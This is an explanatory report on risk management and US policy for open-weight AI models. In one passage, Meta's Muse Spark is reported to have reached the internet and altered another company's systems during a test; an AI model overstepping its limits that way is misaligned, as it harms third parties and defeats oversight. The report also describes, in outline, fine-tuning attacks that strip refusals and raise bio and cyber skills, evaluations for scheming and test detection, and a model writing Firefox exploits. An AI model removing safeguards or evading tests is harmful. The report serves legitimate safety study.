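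Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Stephen Casper of MIT and 21 co-authors, found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, and leading methods repeatedly failed within dozens.

These figures use different units, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. If each step used 16 examples, for instance, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. Defences that held against one kind of attack have failed against another, which is a stronger reason for doubt. The methods that lasted longest tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

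Part of the problem is that research groups choose their own attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering in the same framework. For a designation, the assessor would have to choose the attacks, since a developer could pick the ones its model survives. The assessor should also measure the model at intervals during the attack, because two models can end up equally unsafe after very different amounts of work.

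*The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards intact and with them removed. It tested the biochemical and cyber skills of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and found that the difference grew with model size. A likely reason is that small models have little dangerous knowledge to reveal when they stop refusing. If so, tests of refusals are least informative for larger models, which cause the most concern.

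### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025, its researchers attacked the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would modify that version first.

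The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this role with OpenAI's own training methods, they first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly 0%, while its general ability held up. They then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from a high level and thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

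They wanted to know whether the result came close to OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. They compared it with a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below the High level. To estimate marginal risk, they also compared gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

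The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, errors in written procedures, troubleshooting experiments, and long answers about biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three.

It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, did slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors, and was within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long answers. It clearly beat them only in troubleshooting. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web access.

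Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, as the long-answer test shows. The version that OpenAI intended to release scored zero because it would not answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. But on errors in written procedures, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on puzzles from hacking competitions and on five simulated computer networks. It did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI considered well below "High" in this field. A poor score on such tests is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack alone, but a good score would not prove that it could, since the simulated networks are simpler than those of real companies.

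OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models for harm or give them the same tools. The finding about "High" is less secure, because most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and Wallace and colleagues did not test whether novices achieved more with the model than without it. The finding also relies on OpenAI's own judgement of o3. By then the company was treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the margin may not have been wide.

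OpenAI did let outsiders examine the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an early draft and preliminary results, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had incorporated nine. METR believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent ones. One of these led to a correction. An early version of the test on written procedures had overestimated performance, so OpenAI ran the test again for all the models.

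### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in the same month as gpt-oss, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from acquiring that knowledge at all. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then tested how well the resulting models resisted fine-tuning on the subject.

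According to Casper and colleagues, the filtered models knew much less about the subject and withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The best defences that developers add after the main training withstand several hundred steps. Casper estimated that choosing training data carefully brings a roughly tenfold improvement. O'Brien co-wrote the review that reports these results, so the review isn't an independent check on them.

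The filtering used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model, but it removed many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

A more basic weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, it could still answer questions about biological threats. This matters in practice because many models now search the web. A model that lacks knowledge of biology might be worse at finding and judging the right papers, as human non-experts are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Some unlearning methods stopped models from using supplied information, but fine-tuning undid those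 defences.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. The company filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

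The two results are compatible, because halving the biology data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, depending on how developers do it. Its effects seem to last longer when it covers a whole scientific field than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

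An assessor therefore can't give credit for filtering just because the documentation says it was done. The assessor would have to fine-tune the model, give it relevant texts or a search tool, and measure what it can then do.

### How many developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of the ten most-downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, taking one from each developer.

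| Safety measure | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training designed to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model and its derivatives | 0 of 10 |

Even the six mentions of training data ranged from a sentence or two to a dedicated section, and some concerned later safety training, which is easier to undo. The results were similar for image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. The review recorded only what developers had written down, so some may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Whether they did hardly matters for a public status, since an assessor can't credit an undocumented test.

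The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for the published weights of xAI's Grok 1, Z.AI's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.

In May 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published a broader review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. In it, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

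If a "responsible" status had required all four, only one of the 37 model families reviewed would have qualified. The review covered how developers evaluated their models, so the other 36 were not necessarily dangerous. A body that adopted such a strict standard would have to phase the requirements in or start with almost no holders. Practice may be changing, since Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling with its refusals suppressed before releasing it in July 2026, after the period that Paskov and colleagues covered.

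Companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open weights, according to Casper and colleagues. A skilled attacker can undo any safeguard with enough effort, and a customer choosing a model for a chatbot gains little from knowing how many steps that would take. A designation that brought money or legal protection could strengthen those incentives.

### How far open models trail closed ones

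To judge marginal risk, an assessor also needs to know how close open models are to closed ones. A common method is to take an open model's score on a set of tests, find when a closed model first reached that score, and count how much later the open model reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A ban on Chinese models would therefore have almost doubled the lag for anyone who complied with it.

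Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need for it. In September, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is then:

log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 0.8 × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months

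Mozilla put the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Two fitted lines are weak support for that projection, especially as METR has tested few open models. Earlier in the year, a commenter on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* pointed out that METR's latest evaluation of a Chinese model was from November 2025. Mozilla also cites an average lag of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks.

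The lag in cyber skills may be longer. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Hedlin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at the upper end of that range. The estimates come from different organisations and depend on which tests and models they include, so the difference between them doesn't show that open models fell further behind over the summer.

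All these estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders have been able to test. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between open models and the most capable model is larger. The available models are the right comparison for marginal risk, since an attacker can't use a model that a company keeps to itself.

A lag of a few months also makes test results go out of date quickly. The open models that OpenAI used as a baseline for gpt-oss in mid-2025 would be a poor baseline in December 2026. A designation would have to record the comparison models and the date of the comparison, or a reader might take "adds little risk" as a permanent property of the model.

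The lag behind closed models does not measure how dangerous open models have become in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM 5.3 and the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. This skill is dangerous even if a closed model had it half a year earlier, because the defence depends on how fast users get their updates.

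The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, was only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety.

### What an assessor could test now

An assessor could already check a developer's conduct using public documents, which are enough to establish whether the developer tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of its model, let outsiders review the method, and published the results. The two reviews of model families made this kind of check without the developers' help.

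Testers can also measure, within limits, how dangerous a model is without its safeguards. Others could follow the procedure in OpenAI's study, which is to attack the model, run fixed tests, and compare the result with named models. But OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget and used its own training methods, which few public institutes could match. A cheaper attack may miss some of what the model can do, so it can show that a model is too dangerous to publish but is weaker evidence that a model is safe enough.

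Tamper resistance is harder to turn into a criterion. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so no release could meet a requirement that its safeguards be impossible to remove. A scheme could instead require safeguards to withstand a stated amount of retraining. *TamperBench* and similar toolkits make this possible for particular attacks. But no toolkit yet covers all the ways people modify models, such as merging them, and a pass would apply only to the attacks tested.

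It is also unclear how much resistance would be worth having. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data might be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Without such evidence, any minimum number of steps would be arbitrary.

Claims about training are difficult to verify from the weights. If a developer says it excluded material on dangerous viruses, tests can show that the model knows little about them, but not whether, or how thoroughly, the developer filtered the data. Cryptographic "proofs of training" could in principle confirm what data a model was trained on without revealing it, but producing them for models with billions of weights takes far too much computation. For now, an assessor would need access to the developer's records or would have to judge the model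 only by its behaviour.

An assessor also can't reliably tell which models descend from an approved one. Developers can put hidden marks in a model's weights, but fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current marks undetectable. Comparing two models' weights can reveal common ancestry, but checking one new upload against every repository that Xu and colleagues counted would take 2.1 million comparisons, and platforms may receive thousands of uploads a day. Merged models are even harder to trace because they have several parents. A rule that derivatives inherit or lose the original model's status would therefore depend largely on what their makers declare.

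Some obstacles to testing are legal and easier to remove. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open models do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some use licence terms or technical barriers to hinder tests of their safeguards. A body that awards responsible status could refuse it to any developer that does not permit such tests.

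The most defensible technical criterion at present is a limit on what the model can do after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards and improve its dangerous skills. Tse and colleagues argue that this limit should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose providers can reduce some of the risk by restricting access and using other safeguards. Regulators would have to judge how much stricter, because no experiment has measured how much harm those controls prevent.

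## United States policy on open weights, 2025 to 2026

Since January 2025 the US government has drawn up two schemes for controlling advanced AI models, an export rule and a review before release. The export rule left out open-weight models, and the review reportedly did too. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, have therefore faced fewer controls than closed ones.

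### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Companies would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

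The rule exempted weights that a developer had published. A developer would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to a company in China, but not to post the same file publicly. American export law already exempted most published information, and the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open weights were greater than their risks for the time being.

Closed models less capable than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because nobody would need to steal a model if they could download a better one. This made marginal risk part of the law. Each stronger open release would have raised the baseline and exempted more closed models, however dangerous they were in absolute terms.

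The weight controls had almost no practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

### The voluntary review of frontier models

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

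This is a form of staged release in which the government gets access first. The order does not mention open-weight models, but the same sequence could end with the developer publishing the weights. The order also states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval for releasing a model. The classified test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not identify a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

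On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of the public information about it comes from people briefed at meetings with industry. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document.

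Sources told reporters that officials wanted models as close to public release as possible. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says that submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on staff access and detailed logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, with no single agency in charge. Testing a nearly finished model shows the government roughly what customers will get, but leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem.

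Companies may feel pressure to take part in the review even though it is voluntary. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that executives considered it risky to skip the review, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

### The exclusion of open models

The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk. Axios' sources said it does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk, and that it expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Dahlkamp and colleagues confirmed the exclusion of open models with three people familiar with the policy.

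The White House did not explain the decision publicly. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two likely reasons. A safety review may seem pointless if anyone can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was "extremely interested" in building up American open source.

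The competition argument makes sense as industrial policy. The safeguards argument is weaker, because the order calls for a test of what a model can do, and that test is no less informative when the model's refusals are removed. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss measured dangerous skills with refusals removed.

Some developers of open models saw drawbacks in the exclusion. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), some companies were unsure whether they could submit an open-weight model for review, and others feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. The order does not create any mark of approval, but buyers could treat a review as one. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, which gave them little chance to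 raise the problem.

The exclusion may be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. A White House official later told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入*, 2026).

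Some officials also worried about a double standard, which they thought could discourage American companies from building open models. They recognised that up to 30 days of testing could slow those companies down too. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether its definition had changed.

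Both comparison models existed by mid-August. If open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in October, they should match the comparison models in those skills by about March 2027. The first open model to do so may well be Chinese, and a voluntary American review would be unlikely to include it. An American developer whose model reached the same level a few months later would then face a review over skills that people could already get by downloading the Chinese model.

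### Bans, exemptions and equal treatment

Before the White House finished the framework, public debate was mostly about bans. US officials had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation to train Kimi K3 on the output of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models.

On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups published a statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI among the signatories. The signatories made the familiar arguments about competition and control over data. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and wanted the government to pursue unlawful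 copying through narrower legal measures.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that a ban would deprive defenders of models as capable as the attackers'. That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but requiring a test before release is a much milder measure. The statement could allow such a requirement, depending on what counts as premature.

Anthropic sells closed models and has complained about distillation, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a general ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, and limits on chip exports and large-scale distillation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open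 models strengthen safety and cybersecurity. Both men have commercial interests at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and restrictions on distillation would protect Anthropic's products.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that banning open-weight models would be a terrible idea but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester misconfigured its systems, and the closed version 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new version from the same tests.

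MacCarthy answers the objection that users can strip safeguards from open models by arguing that fine-tuning can also remove them from closed ones. This understates how much control providers keep over hosted models, but the objection still fails if assessors test the open model with its safeguards already removed.

MacCarthy would forbid models that fail and enforce the ban through platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He compares the ban to gun control, which can reduce harm without disarming every criminal. Ordinary companies would probably comply. A skilled attacker with a private copy would not need a platform or a cloud company, so the ban would do least against the people biosecurity and cybersecurity experts worry about most.

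### The Manhattan Institute's bargain

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a different way to bring open models under review. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, a company could get this protection if it committed to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

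Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, who proposed the bargain, want American releases to be regular enough for other companies to plan around. Once the weights are public, many hosting companies can offer the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. That helps customers but reduces the developer's income. Suppose a hypothetical company makes $300 million a year from an older model and would lose most of it by publishing the weights. The legal protection would have to be worth at least as much to the company as the lost income. Companies with little income from older models would find the offer easiest to accept.

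The leading companies also fear that releasing even older models would help others copy them. A schedule that kept the open version well behind the newest hosted one would reduce this risk, but would give the public a less capable model. The law would need to define "capable", perhaps by limiting how far the open model can trail the company's best hosted one. Without such a rule, a company could release a model too weak to be of much use and still claim the law's protection.

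A bad rule for failed evaluations could undo the scheme. A company that kept its antitrust protection when its model failed might welcome failure as an excuse to keep the weights private. If failure ended the protection, the company would push hard for a pass, and a fixed release date would add to the pressure on the evaluator. One workable compromise might be to let the company keep its protection for a limited time while it prepared a safer substitute, such as a smaller model or one trained without the dangerous material.

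Much therefore depends on who does the evaluations, which the proposal's summary calls independent without naming an evaluator. One candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. However, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) says that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The administration also has a stake in the results because it wants more American open models.

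Industry could also evaluate itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, might let leading companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. This would be part of an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. The task force in charge of the accord adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The self-regulatory body would have expertise, but its members would be judging releases that could reduce their own sales. Private auditors would avoid that conflict if a public agency chose and paid them.

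### Bills in Congress and the House report on Chinese models

Congress could replace the voluntary review with binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan): sets no binding federal safety standards.
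- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff): requires government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft): puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The effect of the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act on open weights depends first on whether their definitions of a covered model include open models. If the MONITOR Act's definition does, approval would come before publication, the only point at which the government can still keep the weights from spreading. The FRONTIER Act's power to block a model would also be much more useful before publication than after.

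Liability under the SAFE AI Act would be harder to apply. If someone fine-tunes a published model and the modified model attacks a company's network, a court would have to decide whether it still counts as the original developer's model and whether the attack was unintended. A developer that could be liable for every derivative might stop publishing weights. Limiting liability to risks that the developer should have found before release would give it a reason to test without making it liable for everything others do with the model.

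Other members of Congress are more concerned about where open models come from. In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees began an inquiry into Chinese models (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later to the delivery company DoorDash. They acknowledged that such models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

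The House chairmen's report followed on 20 November. They call US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

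A ban on use in federal contracts is practical because it does not depend on stopping downloads. But it excludes models based on their country of origin. Z.AI would get no credit for letting security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing it, while an American model could qualify without any tests. Contractors would also need to know which models their software is built on, which is difficult because many derivatives have incomplete records.

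### What export controls can reach

An export order in June 2026 showed how much power the government has over a hosted model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have shut down only its own service.

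Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Export controls are poorly suited to Chinese models, because those weights are coming into the United States. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes several alternatives that the administration has considered. One was a 2025 draft order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Others were supply-chain restrictions and an official warning against using the models.

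The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which Axios says would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The list mainly restricts what companies may send to a listed firm, so it is less clear how listing would stop someone from downloading that firm's model from a third party. Cautious companies might avoid the model anyway.

The possible points of control differ in whom they miss:

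| Point of control | What the government could do | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| American developers, before publication | Require a test or licence | Developers abroad |
| Hosting platforms | Order them to remove the files | People with copies, and platforms abroad |
| Cloud companies | Forbid them to run certain models | People with their own hardware, foreign clouds, and users of unrecognised derivatives |
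| Federal contractors | Forbid use in government work | Everyone else |
| Chip exports | Limit the computing power available abroad | Developers who already have enough chips, and users of small models |

Regulation before publication reaches the fewest developers, but it is the only way to keep a model's weights from spreading at all. It might also face a constitutional challenge. American courts have treated source code as protected speech, but they have not settled whether model weights, which are numbers that people can't read as they read code, get the same protection. A requirement to test a model and report the results would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing it.

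## Developers' and researchers' criteria for a responsible release, 2026

In 2026 a Brussels think tank, an American developer, and a Chinese developer working with a safety organisation each published criteria for when a model's weights are safe enough to publish. Neither the American review nor the EU's exemption for open-source models sets out such criteria. All three proposals replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access, but they differ over who should decide and what to compare a new model with.

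### Tiers of openness

Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations finished *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it in February 2026. They argue that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. They don't name or number their tiers, but their recommendations imply four levels of access:

- anyone can download the weights;
- only researchers with verified credentials can download them, as with medical databases such as the UK Biobank;
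- outsiders can use the model in a closed test environment, or sandbox, but never get the weights;
- most of the world has no access, because no form of release is safe enough.

Most current models could probably stay at the most open level. A model would move to a stricter level if tests showed that it exceeded a danger threshold in a specific scenario, such as helping someone attack a power grid. A model could also move to a more open level, because better methods of tracing copies or stronger defences outside the model might eventually make it safe to publish more capable models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA as an example of such a defence.

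When developers share weights only with verified researchers, someone may still leak them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox avoids this problem but rules out research that needs direct access to the weights.

The three researchers leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They recommend the "safety case", a format the UK institute uses. It consists of a precise claim about a model's safety, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. An example of such a claim is that the model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent.

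In biology, for example, experts may struggle to agree on a threshold. Two American reports from 2025, one by the National Academies and one by RAND, found that AI could not yet create a biological weapon without considerable human expertise. The Academies had mainly examined specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, while RAND had evaluated general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance. An institute that relied on the Academies' report might only monitor open models, while one that relied on RAND's might restrict them.

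*Beyond the Binary* also compares how two developers treated capable models in 2025. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 with few restrictions, and this version scored higher on general benchmarks. The contrast is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

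Their complaint about oversight is stronger. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own rules and against a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

A tiered system could also conflict with the openness labels. Publishing the training data and code earns a model a better label but can make it easier to retrain for harmful purposes. The developer of a powerful model might therefore have to withhold material that the Digital Public Goods Alliance requires.

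### Stages of access and the Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines explained its approach to releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, about two weeks after it published its Inkling model in July 2026. The company considers both the model and the "ecosystem" it enters. It examines what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible the model is, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. For the ecosystem, it examines whether organisations can patch their systems or catch attacks in time, and whether researchers are developing better defences.

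These two aims can pull against each other. Defenders need capable models to prepare, but every expansion of access also lets in more people who could misuse the model. Thinking Machines would therefore widen access gradually:

| Kind of access | Who gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | Selected defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the model |
| Fine-tuning a hosted model | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect or block attacks |
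| Direct access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Study how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them |
| Monitored use | The public | Look for patterns of misuse while the developer still has control |
| Downloadable weights | The public | Let anyone run, study and change the model |

A model doesn't have to pass through all of these stages, and may never reach the last one. The company would choose the most open option the evidence supports. A model it holds back could become safe to publish later, once defences improve.

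Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model while the provider monitors them and can cut them off. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. The argument for the stage is still sound, although it doesn't fully protect a model's safeguards either.

The company mainly assessed whether publishing the weights of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful skills easier to use. It carried out three kinds of tests.

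Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether the models could apply that knowledge. The staff also tried a wide range of harmful requests, including some in which the model could operate software tools. Another test paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Such pairs can show whether a model refuses too much or too little.

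Four outside organisations tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could detect testing.

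Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. These versions did no better than existing open-weight models. The company concluded from all three kinds of tests that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

This was more thorough than most developers' published testing, but a weaker worst-case test than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply with harmful requests, but does not describe training them to improve their dangerous skills, as OpenAI did. A well-funded attacker might therefore elicit more dangerous capabilities from Inkling than the company did. The outside testers also compared Inkling's safeguards with those of other open models, which is a weak standard because those safeguards are usually easy to remove.

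The ecosystem's readiness seems to have had little influence on the decision to release Inkling. The company reasoned that defenders already faced downloadable models at least as capable, so releasing it would change little. That argument will not work for a model more capable than those already available, and readiness matters most for such a model.

Thinking Machines calls its approach a high-level framework and not a complete release standard. It has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should halt its progress, or how to measure readiness. It plans to publish criteria for access and "stop conditions" as it learns from Inkling and later models. Until then, outsiders can't tell what test result would have led the company to keep Inkling's weights private.

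### Four dimensions and three zones

In April 2024 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a report whose title translates as *Responsible Open Sourcing of Foundation Models*. Tse and colleagues cite it for the point that open weights save other developers time and money. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework that applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the most advanced models, so that it does not burden ordinary open projects.

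The framework has four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
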